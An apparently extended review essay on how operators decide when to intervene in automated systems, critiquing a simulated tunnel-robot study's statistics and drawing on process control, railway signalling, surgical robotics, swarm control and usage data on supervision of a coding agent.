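The effect of the mistake depends on how consistent people are. Let ρ be the correlation between one person's timings in different runs, after allowing for the group and the run. An average of four correlated timings varies more than an average of four independent ones, by a factor of 1 + 3ρ in the variance, so the corrected value is

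F = 5.35 / (1 + 3ρ)

The table gives the resulting p-values for several levels of consistency.

| ρ | Corrected F | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.35 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 4.12 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 3.34 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 2.82 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 0.14 |

The result stays significant at the usual 0.05 level only if ρ is less than about 0.19. Jiang and colleagues don't report ρ, but they could check whether the result holds with their existing data, for instance by averaging each person's four timings before comparing the groups.

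It still seems more likely than not that the novices really were quicker to act. The estimated gap is large, both of the other groups waited longer, and knowledgeable people had a good reason to wait because the robot could recover. The size of the gap is less trustworthy, since small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Makin and Orban de Xivry illustrate this with two unrelated variables. In samples of 15, the correlations that reach significance by chance are between about 0.5 and 0.75, while in samples of 100 they are only about 0.2 to 0.25.

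Jiang and colleagues also report that novices' timings varied less than the other groups', which they attribute to novices relying on obvious cues. But they found no significant difference in spread, so the smaller variation could be due to chance.

### Where they sent the robot

Most participants at every experience level placed the waypoint close to the robot. They differed more in which direction they sent the robot. Experienced participants consistently directed it away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often sent it the wrong way, which led to detours, and in the narrow-tunnel run they sent it into the tunnel where it would get stuck.

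Jiang and colleagues report a significant effect of expertise on where people placed their waypoints, with an F of 3.40. On 24 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.050 if people have no consistent habits, and higher if they do. Also, if most people place the waypoint near the robot and novices act a minute earlier, novices' waypoints will be in different places even if they aim as well as experts. The direction of the waypoints is a better indication of skill, but Jiang and colleagues only plot the averages and don't test the difference.

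Some of the printed figures for waypoints also contradict each other. Recalculating F from the sums of squares in the same table gives 11.7 for the effect of the run, not the reported 35.97. For the interaction, which measures whether the gap between groups changes from run to run, it gives about 4.1, whereas Jiang and colleagues report 0.12. An F of 0.12 would give no sign that the gap changes between runs, but if 4.1 is correct, the gap clearly depends on the run, and an overall statement about where experts place their waypoints would be misleading. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures which value is right.

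### Whether the help worked

The area explored after the intervention is a better test of expertise, because it doesn't depend on the designer's opinion. Experienced operators achieved the highest coverage. Intermediates at first covered more than the robot alone, but then levelled off. Novices' coverage did not differ significantly from that of the robot alone, and some of their interventions reduced it.

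Jiang and colleagues report that both experienced and intermediate participants outperformed the novices and the unaided robot, with p-values below 0.001. These values can't be right, because each difference between two groups contributes to the overall F, and an F of only 2.97 limits how large any difference can be. With that F, no pair of groups could have a p-value below about 0.004, even without adjusting for multiple comparisons. The reported p-value of 0.003 for the waypoint comparison between experienced participants and novices is also too low, since the lowest possible value there is about 0.01.

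The evidence for an overall effect of group on area is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value is 0.036, but it rises to at least about 0.052 if the unit of analysis is the person rather than the run. The table also gives a residual sum of squares of 351 million, which seems to be a harmless misprint. That figure would make every F value in that part of the table tiny, but all the reported F values and effect sizes fit a residual of about 2.3 million.

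Another weakness is that the comparison with the unaided robot seems to rest on only one robot run per tunnel. The degrees of freedom imply 112 values for area, and 108 of those come from participants, which leaves four for the robot. If the simulator's results vary between runs, a single run may have been unusually good or bad. And if that run was the recording itself, the researchers had picked it because the robot got into difficulties. Restarting the robot from the same place without a waypoint might sometimes have freed it too. To find out how much a waypoint helped, the researchers would have to repeat the simulation many times from the moment of intervention, with and without the waypoint.

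There is reasonable support for the claim that novices intervene earlier. It is plausible but unproven that experienced people's help works better. Jiang and colleagues also claim that experts' delay let the robot recover and made it more efficient. The study didn't test this, because experienced participants both waited longer and pointed the robot in better directions, and either could explain the extra coverage.

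Intermediate participants waited about as long as experienced ones before intervening, but often misdirected the robot, as novices did. If they really covered more ground than novices and slightly less than the experienced group, then the benefit probably came partly from waiting and partly from good directions. A further simulation could check this by giving the robot an experienced operator's waypoint when a novice intervened. If the robot then did nearly as well as with the experienced operator's own timing, patience would matter less than knowing where to send it.

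### The run where the robot did better alone

Human help generally improved coverage in three of the runs, but in the overlooked-tunnel run the robot did better by itself. It had no serious difficulty for most of the mission. Near the end, it reached an intersection and chose a longer tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one.

Only a few participants noticed this mistake and corrected it. It was probably hard to see because the robot kept moving normally and didn't hit anything. Only its choice of route was bad, so an operator had to remember which tunnels it had visited to recognise that it was wasting time.

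Unfortunately, Jiang and colleagues don't say which group those few participants belonged to, though expertise might have mattered most in that run. They found no significant interaction between group and run for coverage, so there is no evidence that experience kept people from interfering with a robot that was doing well. However, the test is weak because only five participants were experienced.

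The other participants had evidently intervened for different reasons. One intermediate participant reported acting after the robot had stood against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds. People expected to intervene at some point, and someone who has to use a single intervention in every run will eventually find something that looks like trouble. The result may reflect that expectation as much as the robot's competence. Jiang and colleagues think a robot can do better without human help when the task closely matches what it was programmed for, and they consider this consistent with the group's field missions. A single simulated tunnel is weak evidence for this general claim, but it does show that needless interventions can make a mission go worse.

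### What people said they were watching for

After each run, participants explained why they had intervened. Novices mostly mentioned things that were easy to see, such as the robot stopping, standing near a wall or retracing its route. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with experienced participants, who said they gave the robot time and stepped in when it was inefficient or had failed. But retracing a route is inefficient, so at least some novices were judging efficiency too.

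The account of how experienced operators reason also has less evidence behind it than it seems to. Jiang and colleagues quote one expert on giving the robot time before intervening and "another expert" on patience, but both remarks are attributed to the same participant, P22, who may not be typical of the five experts. They also don't report how many people in each group mentioned each cue.

After the dead-end run, P22, an operator with substantial experience, believed they had acted too early and thought the robot would probably have returned to the most efficient task "if I had been more patient". This belief may have been partly mistaken, since the robot in the recording eventually got stuck at a dead end. P22 might have been right that the robot would get over the immediate difficulty, but had no way of knowing about the next one.

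The intermediate participant who waited 10 to 20 seconds said they did so because the robot sometimes recovers on its own in that time. This is close to the waiting rule, although the participant was new to the simulator and may have learned it from other robots or from the earlier runs.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest that some novices adapted during the session and began to intervene for efficiency. Their example is P5, who said after the first run that they "could have intervened quicker" because the robot had not moved for some time. After the second run, P5 reported redirecting the robot as soon as they saw continued difficulty. P5 may have been learning to act sooner, which is the opposite of what the more experienced participants did.

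The timings don't suggest that novices became more patient over the runs. If they had, and everyone did the runs in the same order, the gap between novices and the others should have shrunk from one run to the next. That would have appeared as an interaction between group and run, but the reported interaction for timing is very small (F = 0.40, p = 0.875). However, there were only four runs, and novices didn't see the results of their interventions, so they had little to learn from except the robot's behaviour before they intervened.

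### Confidence and asking for help

Participants rated their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. Novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.17. Only 19 people gave a rating; four novices and four intermediates did not. Jiang and colleagues conclude that novices may overestimate their abilities, while intermediates are more aware of their limitations.

These numbers also contain errors. The reported F is 23.29, but the printed averages and standard deviations give about 9. The average of 4.17 is also impossible for seven people giving whole-number ratings, since a total of 29 gives 4.14 and a total of 30 gives 4.29. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding anomalies in published results, describes this check, known as GRIM, and notes that an impossible average usually means carelessness. Six ratings totaling 25 would give 4.17,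 so perhaps only six intermediates gave ratings, rather than the seven reported. The main result still holds, because an F of 9 is significant (p is about 0.002).

The confidence ratings are harder to interpret. The novices do seem overconfident, since they were as confident as the experienced participants even though their help was on average no better than leaving the robot alone. But none of the participants saw what their waypoints achieved, so they had little to base a rating on except their general impression of the task. And if the intermediates' help really was better than the novices', the intermediates' low ratings could just as well mean that they underestimated themselves. To distinguish these possibilities, Jiang and colleagues would need to compare each person's confidence with the results of their own interventions.

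They also asked how help should begin. All but two participants said they would help a robot that asked for it, and the other two had no preference. Most people wanted the robot to ask explicitly instead of leaving them to notice a problem (χ² = 12.67, p = 0.0018). If this test compared three answers with an even split, 16 or 17 of the 27 people preferred an explicit request.

Most participants wanted the robot to tell them when it needed help. Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as especially strong among novices, and experienced participants as more willing to step in unasked. That difference is less clear than the overall preference, because their test found no significant effect of expertise and the experienced group had only five people, so one or two different answers could have changed the result. Requests for help would have been useful when the robot got stuck against an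 obstacle, if it could detect that it was stuck. They probably would not have helped at the overlooked tunnel, where the robot kept driving as if nothing were wrong.

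## Do skilled operators in other fields also intervene less and later?

In Jiang and colleagues' simulated tunnels, novices stepped in earlier than people familiar with robots. Research on factories, power supply and railways provides some evidence that skilled operators also make fewer adjustments, at least when the system responds slowly, but much less evidence that they act later. An operator who can foresee trouble often prepares for it before a beginner notices anything.

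### Few adjustments to slow processes

Most of the older research is about process control, which means keeping a temperature, a flow or some other quantity on target in an industrial plant. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) writes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with as few actions as possible, and the output reaches its new value smoothly and quickly. With an inexperienced operator, the output swings above and below the target.

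This line of research goes back to an experiment that Crossman and Cooke published in 1962. Operators had to heat a beaker of water to a chosen temperature and keep it there (Jelsma and Bijlstra, 1990, *Process*). The water took several minutes to respond fully to the heater. People very easily set the temperature swinging up and down over about ten minutes (Attwood, 1969, *The interaction between human and automatic control*).

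Umbers (1976), in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*, reviews this experiment and the ones that followed it. He distinguishes closed-loop control, in which the operator responds to the current thermometer reading, from open-loop control, in which she picks a setting she knows from experience and lets it take effect. Kragt and Landeweerd (1974) watched people learn to control an air mixer. At first they followed the temperature closely, overshooting and then undershooting. Later they closed the valve, waited, opened it fully, waited again and made one slight correction. Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak (1986), in *Acquisition of Process Control Skills*, repeated the water experiment on a computer with up to four baths at once. Their operators also made fewer control actions and relied more on open-loop control as they gained experience.

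These people were controlling a process by hand, whereas a robot's operator supervises a machine that does the controlling, so turning down a heater is not quite the same decision as taking over from an autonomous system. But in both cases the system keeps changing after the last command, and another command can spoil a change already under way.

### Why delay leads to overcorrection

Attwood worked for a British paper company and studied how its operators controlled the weight of the paper with a valve that let pulp into the machine. The weight typically began to change about three minutes after they moved the valve. It then covered 63% of the remaining distance to its new value about every 20 minutes.

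On these figures, only about 45% of an adjustment's effect appears after 15 minutes, and 94% after an hour. Suppose an operator checks the paper after 15 minutes, mistakes the missing 55% for an error and moves the valve by another 55% of the original adjustment. His two adjustments add up to 155% of what he needed, so the paper will end up well past the target. He then has to reverse, and if he judges the reversal too early as well, he will overshoot in the other direction.

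Attwood recorded this happening one night at a paper mill. The paper's weight had to come down from 22.9 to 21.3 pounds on the trade's scale, and the machineman closed the valve considerably at 22:05. A sample at 22:20 weighed 22.6, so he closed it further. The sample at 22:50 was on target and he left the valve alone, but part of his earlier adjustment had not yet taken effect, and the next sample was too light at 20.2. He opened the valve in two steps, got a sample of 22.1 and closed it again. The swings continued until 04:00. By then the valve was back exactly where he had first put it, so he would have reached the target without any of the later adjustments.

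The man at the valve was a working papermaker. The machinemen Attwood interviewed had all learned from experience roughly how far to turn the valve, and this man's first setting was correct. They all knew that the valve acted with a delay, but none of them knew what the delay was really like. An operator who expects the whole effect to arrive at once will see half of it and think the setting is wrong. Experience may not correct this, because an operator who keeps adjusting never sees what a single adjustment does. Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, similarly expects operators to have trouble learning how a process behaves when causes and effects are far apart in time.

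Attwood studied the problem under controlled conditions, using a kettle to heat running water that then flowed through 18 feet of copper pipe before reaching a thermometer. Participants had to raise the temperature, for example from 40°C to 55°C. One participant, whom Attwood calls typical of the good ones, never got the temperature under control in his first trial and needed 70 minutes in his second. In his third he overshot less but still wasn't really in control. Systems engineers did slightly better. Many of them made extra adjustments in the first trial, deliberately disturbing the temperature to learn how the system responded.

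Attwood then let a new group adjust the heater only once every five minutes. They still overshot at first, but most of them gained control in their first trial. He shows charts of individual participants instead of averages, so it is hard to say how much the restriction helped. But these people had no more experience than the first group, which suggests that much of a beginner's difficulty comes from adjusting too often. An unskilled operator can also make few adjustments because a rule or a slow control panel prevents her from making more.

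### Leaving an error alone because it will correct itself

Bainbridge's 1974 study gives reason to be wary of counting actions. Her operators distributed electricity to five steel-melting furnaces, which together were limited to an average of 50 megawatts over each half-hour. The steelworks paid a severe penalty if they exceeded this limit, but made less steel if they used less power. Experienced operators and university students both ran a simulation of the task, and measures of their control behaviour differed little between the groups.

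This doesn't fit the idea that experts hardly touch the controls, but the comparison wasn't sensitive. The job required only nine or ten actions an hour, so the counts contained little information about how people made decisions. Bainbridge therefore asked them to think aloud, and the groups did differ in what they said.

When the furnaces were using too much power, an experienced controller first checked whether one of them was about to enter a stage that needed less. If the coming drop would offset the excess, he didn't need to do anything. Suppose the furnaces use 60 megawatts for the first 15 minutes of a half-hour, then 40 for the rest because one of them has finished melting. The average is 50. Cutting the power in response to the reading of 60 would be unnecessary, and at some stages a cut also harms the steel. Inexperienced controllers at first reacted to errors in this way and only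 slowly learned to take future events into account.

The experienced controller left the error alone because he could often predict when the correction would come and how large it would be. This is a better reason than the operator has in the waiting rule, since she doesn't know whether her robot will recover and can only go by how long she has waited. The controller's predictions also let him act at once when no correction was coming, instead of waiting to see.

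Looking ahead also let the operator plan his response earlier. While power use was still acceptable, he went through the furnaces, predicted the next large change and worked out whether it would take the total too high. If so, he chose what to do in advance and acted when the change came. A beginner would start thinking about the problem only once the reading had risen. Bainbridge also cites Beishon's study of a man running a baking oven, who kept a mental list of events and tasks for the next half-hour to an hour.

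Planning had its own risks. Sometimes another furnace changed stage and made a planned cut unnecessary, but the controller might make it anyway because he hadn't updated his prediction. Other people kept considering finer details of a decision and had difficulty committing to it. What people say aloud is an incomplete record of what they think, and Bainbridge's diagram of the experienced routine comes from a single melting-shop manager. Her evidence shows that experienced controllers can look ahead in this way, but not how many of them do.

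Researchers may also miss differences in skill if nothing goes wrong while they are watching. Umbers describes a 1962 study in which Spencer compared operators at a liquid washing plant and found differences only in abnormal conditions, which were too rare to investigate properly.

### Experienced signallers who behave differently

Railway signalling is closer to supervising robots. On parts of the British network, a system called Automatic Route Setting sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers watch it and intervene when they think it will make a poor choice. They rarely switch it off. More often they disable it on one section of track, or set a route themselves before it can. It doesn't show which route it will set, so they have to predict this from experience.

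Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 of these signallers at work, mostly once each, for 90 minutes at the same time of day. Every five seconds, an observer noted whether they were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. All of them had used the system for at least five years. Even so, the time they spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19% and averaged 9%. Signallers who worked at the same workstation with nearly identical traffic also differed. One signaller chose not to use the automation at all.

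Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it less unpredictable and trusted it more overall. Of six statements about the system's reliability and competence, the groups differed on only one, a reliability statement that the signaller could rely on the system to function as it should.

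Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding, rather than reliability or competence, was the main difference between the groups, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. The clearest result for understanding has a t-value of 2.85 and the clearest for reliability 2.43, a small difference with only 13 people, and no test compared the two. With 19 statements, about one should reach significance by chance, and none of the results would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. But seven did reach significance, all in the expected direction, so at least some of them probably reflect real differences.

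It is also unclear what the signallers' understanding consisted of, because they rated it themselves and nobody checked whether they could predict what the system would do. A signaller who understands the system well may leave it alone because she knows she doesn't need to intervene. Another may leave it alone for other reasons and come to feel that she understands it because it rarely surprises her. If the system works well most of the time, both would give the same answers.

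The amount of time spent intervening does not show whether an intervention was early or late, or whether it was needed. Balfe and colleagues point out that some signallers may have acted in advance and dealt with problems quickly, or even prevented them. A person's level of intervention was also not always stable. Of the three signallers they happened to observe twice, one behaved almost identically both times. Another behaved differently, but had to deal with disruption one of the times. The third intervened far more on one day than on the other, at the same workstation, although everything was reportedly running smoothly on both days.

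In a pilot study, the researchers noticed that signallers waiting for the right moment to intervene often sat upright with a hand on the control, watching one spot on the screen. At other times they leaned back, sometimes with their hands behind their heads. A command log would be blank in both cases, even though the signaller sitting upright has already decided to act. Recording posture and gaze would help researchers who study patience distinguish deliberate waiting from inattention.

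Experts in other fields also differ from one another, like the search and rescue operators in Robinson and colleagues' study. Umbers describes a simulated air traffic control task in which Sperandio (1971) compared the order in which people would land the aircraft. They agreed when traffic was light, because direct routes were available, and when it was heavy, because they fell back on standard procedures. They agreed less in moderate traffic, when they had more freedom. Experts who disagree are therefore not necessarily making mistakes. There may be several good ways to run a quiet railway, some of which require more interventions than others.

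### When the operator causes the trouble

The difficulties so far have come from the system or its surroundings, but an operator who works alongside a machine can also create situations it can't handle. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that moves the camera during keyhole surgery, a job a human assistant normally does. They used it in two operations to remove a pig's kidney, one by a surgeon with 27 years of experience and one by a surgeon with five.

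The senior surgeon finished in 16.2 minutes and never had to correct the camera. The robot worked without human involvement 90.8% of the time, and the only interruptions were for wiping the lens. The less experienced surgeon took 35.4 minutes and needed four manual interventions, and the robot worked without human involvement 76.6% of the time. During this operation the pig's bowel swelled and fluid leaked, which Gao and colleagues attribute partly to the surgeon's handling. Because the swollen bowel looked like connective tissue, the robot misclassified it and moved the camera when it shouldn't have.

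The trial tested only one surgeon at each level, each on a different animal, so it can't show that experience caused the difference. The second pig might have given the senior surgeon trouble too. But the trial illustrates how a count of interventions can mislead. The less experienced surgeon intervened more often, and may have been right to do so every time, because the robot had encountered something outside its range. Gao and colleagues also modelled the robot's behaviour on that of experts, and they think the senior surgeon's standardised way of working suited it. Such a robot may need less help from an expert simply because the expert works more predictably.

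### Stalls that may clear and dangers that grow

A stalled robot loses time, but it will usually be no harder to rescue in 20 seconds than it is now, so waiting is fairly safe. Waiting could destroy a robot that is slipping slowly down a slope towards a drop. The robot may come to rest by itself, but every second of sliding leaves less room to save it.

The waiting rule, Kλq(t) > c, needs only one change to cover this. Suppose that K, the cost of intervening, grows by a fraction g each second. Waiting one more second then adds gK to the cost of a later rescue, so it is worthwhile only as long as

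K(t)·[λq(t) − g] > c

If the problem gets harder to fix at a faster rate than it is likely to fix itself, the term in brackets is negative and waiting can't help, even if the delay itself does no harm. With the earlier numbers, the best wait falls from about 21 seconds to about 16 if the problem gets 2% harder to fix each second. Above roughly 4.7% per second, the operator should act immediately, even though four out of five of these incidents would have ended well without her.

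An operator who can tell a slide from a stall should therefore intervene quickly in a slide and wait longer in a stall. A novice who can't tell them apart might wait ten seconds in both cases. Their average waiting times could be the same, and the expert would look patient in a study that included only stalls but quick in one that included only slides. All four runs in the tunnel experiment ended with a robot that was stuck or had overlooked a tunnel, so they could show patience but little of an operator's skill at spotting a growing danger.

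Road traffic contains many dangers of the second kind. A driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars has good reason to brake before a child appears, because the distance she has left to stop in is shrinking. Most balls may not have a child behind them, so many of these early reactions will be unnecessary. They are still sound decisions, since needless braking only delays her by a few seconds, while failing to brake could kill someone. In terms of signal detection theory, a good driver should have a low criterion here, and waiting for stronger evidence to avoid needless braking is a mistake.

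The delayed response that makes frequent action counterproductive in slow systems also makes early action necessary. Attwood mentions how difficult it is to set a submarine down on the seabed. Because a submarine responds slowly, a correction that the crew makes only when the error becomes obvious may come too late to prevent a collision. A skilled crew would therefore want to make few corrections but would have to make them early. Attwood says one of the most useful aids was a display that predicted the submarine's position over the next seven minutes.

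Bainbridge warns in *Ironies of Automation* that an automatic controller can compensate for a developing failure, hiding the trend until it is beyond control. If a heating system springs a leak, for instance, the controller may keep the temperature steady by opening a valve further and further, until the valve can't open any more. An operator who knows the system might notice the unusual valve position and step in while the temperature is still steady. To a colleague watching only the temperature, the intervention would look needless.

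How much an expert's foresight can help depends on how fast the danger develops. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable where operators can leave a process for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Where a failure can develop within a few seconds without warning, as in some nuclear reactors, she argues that the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences would be unacceptable, she argues that they shouldn't build the plant.

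## How do novices change with practice?

Comparing beginners with experts can't show what practice does, because people who stay long enough to become experts may have been different from the start. Following the same people over many trials avoids this problem, but few researchers have done it with operators who decide when to step in. The newest figures, from users of an AI coding agent, cover far more people than any laboratory study but are harder to interpret.

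### Learning the right moment

In a 2015 experiment by Nagavalli and colleagues, operators had to choose when to tell a swarm that was forming one shape to form another. The researchers compared the operators' timing with the calculated best moment and found that people can learn to come close to it.

According to Nagavalli and colleagues, this requires the operator both to understand what the swarm is doing now and to predict how a command will change it. The earlier made-up example, in which robots heading for a meeting point have to stop 2 metres short of it, shows why prediction is hard to learn from results alone.

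| New target sent after | Time until the robots are in place |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 14 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 18 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 22 seconds | 44 seconds |

An operator who sends the target after 10 seconds does about as well as one who sends it after 20. If she knows only the total time, she can tell that she missed the best moment but not whether she was early or late. To find out, she has to try other moments or watch how the robots move after the command. Their movement is easy to interpret when a single group travels along a straight line, because the robots either keep going or turn back. It is much harder to interpret in a swarm where every robot is adjusting to its neighbours.

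People did better when the display made the swarm's consensus variables easy to see. These are the quantities that robots average with their neighbours until they match, such as the heading in Walker's swarm. An operator with such a display may need less practice, because she can see what she would otherwise have to infer.

Practice also may not lead all operators to the same timing. Walker and colleagues gave operators a second command, which pulled distant robots together and pushed crowded ones apart. Operators who used it after most heading commands kept the swarm together better, but the swarm strayed further from the direction they wanted. Those who used it less often gave the robots more time to agree on a heading, but the swarm searched less ground. The number of targets found did not differ between these groups. A companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in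 the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), calls these "two different, but equally successful strategies". With only 63 missions, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in success.

These operators had ten minutes of training, and Walker and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions so that learning would not distort the comparison. The operators therefore came up with their strategies almost at once, and more practice might have changed them. The strategies still complicate the measurement of learning, because if two timings work equally well, a learner who moves away from the group's average timing isn't necessarily getting worse. Researchers need to look at results as well as timing.

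### How trust follows a system's faults

Operators also have to learn how much they can leave to the machine. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could control parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their manual control. A fault affected trust over several trials.

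A simple invented rule produces the same pattern. Suppose that trust and performance both run from 0 to 1, and that after each trial trust moves 30% of the way towards the machine's latest performance. The machine normally performs at 0.90, and the operator's trust starts at the same level. One bad trial at 0.30 lowers trust to 0.72. Three good trials then raise it only to 0.77, 0.81 and 0.84. If the fault continues instead, trust falls to 0.59, 0.51 and 0.44 over those three trials. Two operators with equal hours of practice could therefore treat the machine quite differently because one recently saw a fault.

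How much operators used the automatic controllers depended on their self-confidence and individual biases as well as their trust. Lee's model combined all three and accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. The biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, which they probably held before the study.

This makes the effect of practice on interventions hard to predict. Operators have a reason to take over more often as they get better at running the plant by hand, and a reason to take over less often as they watch the automation succeed. Most operators get some of both kinds of practice, so the number of interventions could go up, go down or stay the same even if they keep learning.

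Trust also affects how closely people watch automation. Lee's operators checked it more often when they didn't trust it, and Muir and Moray found that people monitored it less the more they trusted it. How trust develops is less certain. Muir and Moray concluded that it rests first on faith, then on dependability, and later on predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

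### How fast skill grows

Airport baggage screening shows more clearly how a skill grows over hundreds of hours. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-year study of 5,717 screeners. Their ability to detect prohibited items rose with the logarithm of their hours of computer-based training. The gains were large up to about 50 hours and smaller after that.

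On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of training hours adds the same improvement. A screener who goes from 5 to 10 hours improves as much as one who goes from 50 to 100, although the second needs ten times as much extra training. Screeners keep improving after 50 hours, but each further improvement takes much longer. European rules require at least six hours of training and testing every six months, so a screener who did only the minimum would need more than four years to reach 50 hours.

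If learning to supervise a robot follows a similar curve, a short experiment will measure only the steepest part. The novice in the tunnel experiment who resolved to act sooner had supervised only one run.

The time scale may differ for operators of autonomous systems, though. Screeners were gaining domain expertise rather than system experience, and they typically trained without an automatic aid. They can also find out after each training image whether it contained a weapon. An operator who takes over from a robot usually gets no such feedback, so she may need many more hours to learn as much.

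### 750 sessions with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on people learning to supervise an AI agent in their own work. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reads files, edits programs and runs commands. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval. They could also interrupt the agent at any point.

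Anthropic measured both behaviours against the number of sessions a user had completed. It counted interruptions per turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |

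Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also stopped it more often. Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong or needs a new direction. Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent.

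This is a plausible account of how an expert would supervise, and it resembles the older findings about process control. The experienced user no longer reacts to every small step but is ready to act when the work as a whole goes off course. She may also lose little by dropping the approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Many prompts concern harmless commands, but paid testers in a company study also became worse at catching dangerous ones as a session went on.

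The rate of interruptions nearly doubles with practice, but that is only about four more interruptions per hundred turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change as slight.

The shift to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If people interrupted at a fixed rate in each mode, all sessions had the same number of turns, and only the share of auto-approved sessions changed, from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns under auto-approval and only 1% under manual approval for the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9%. That gap is possible but seems unlikely. Probably either people also change how they behave within each mode, or new and experienced users differ in some other way.

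### Who reaches 750 sessions?

One such difference is that many new users never become experienced ones. Anthropic's two curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published them 152 days later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have averaged about five a day, including weekends. These unusually heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning.

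An invented example shows that dropouts alone could produce both of Anthropic's trends. Suppose two thirds of new users are cautious people who auto-approve 10% of their sessions and interrupt 3% of turns. The other third are enthusiasts who auto-approve 40% and interrupt 9%. Together they auto-approve 20% of sessions and interrupt 5% of turns. If all the cautious users quit before session 750, the remaining users auto-approve 40% and interrupt 9%, even though no individual's behavior has changed.

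Real dropouts are surely less tidy than in this example, but developers do differ from one another as it assumes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave their coding agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%.

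Anthropic could largely settle whether practice makes people auto-approve more by checking, in data it already has, how those who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first ten. If they already auto-approved 40% of sessions then, practice had little effect on their rate.

### Defaults, harder tasks and better models

As Anthropic acknowledges, the rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% may also partly reflect people finding the setting rather than gaining trust in the agent. Manual approval is the default, so even someone who wanted auto-approval from the start had to discover it. This wouldn't directly explain why people interrupted more.

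In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans to "auto mode". In this mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, so the user no longer has to approve them one by one. New users on these plans now start with much of the freedom that experienced users used to choose, which makes approval settings harder to use as a measure of experience.

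Harder tasks could account for some of the extra interruptions, as Anthropic notes. In its data, people interrupt more often when the goal is complex. Work on Claude Code also became more ambitious over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that the value of the average session rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

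More ambitious requests also tend to make turns longer, which gives users more opportunities to interrupt. In the same analysis, a novice's prompt set off about five actions by the agent, and an expert's about twelve. Anthropic's classifier rated people's expertise in the task, not how long they had used the product. But if turns grew by the same factor as users gained experience with the product, the trend would reverse when measured per action. New users would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users about 0.75 times.

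Better models should give people good reason to auto-approve more, but less reason to interrupt. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, more capable agents needed fewer corrections from a simulated user. That user could respond only after the agent had finished a turn, so the benchmark doesn't measure interruptions. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

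The staff were also gaining experience during those months, yet they intervened less. Perhaps better models outweighed any tendency of experienced people to intervene more, or perhaps sessions became shorter. Experience and the passage of time are hard to separate, because everyone reaches their 750th session later than their 10th, and habits can change quickly in the meantime. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. A fairer test of experience would compare new and long-standing users in the same week, with the same model and similar tasks.

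### Are experienced users watching?

Anthropic's interpretation holds only if experienced users keep watching the agent after they stop approving its actions. Some evidently do, since 57% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, or changed more than they asked. Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

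Others leave the agent alone for long stretches. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with their usual agents and then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised. The developers distinguished monitoring the agent from waiting, when they turned to something else. One planned the next task while waiting, and another reported doing other work or watching YouTube. A third would read the agent's output for a while, leave, then come back and stop the agent if something seemed really off.

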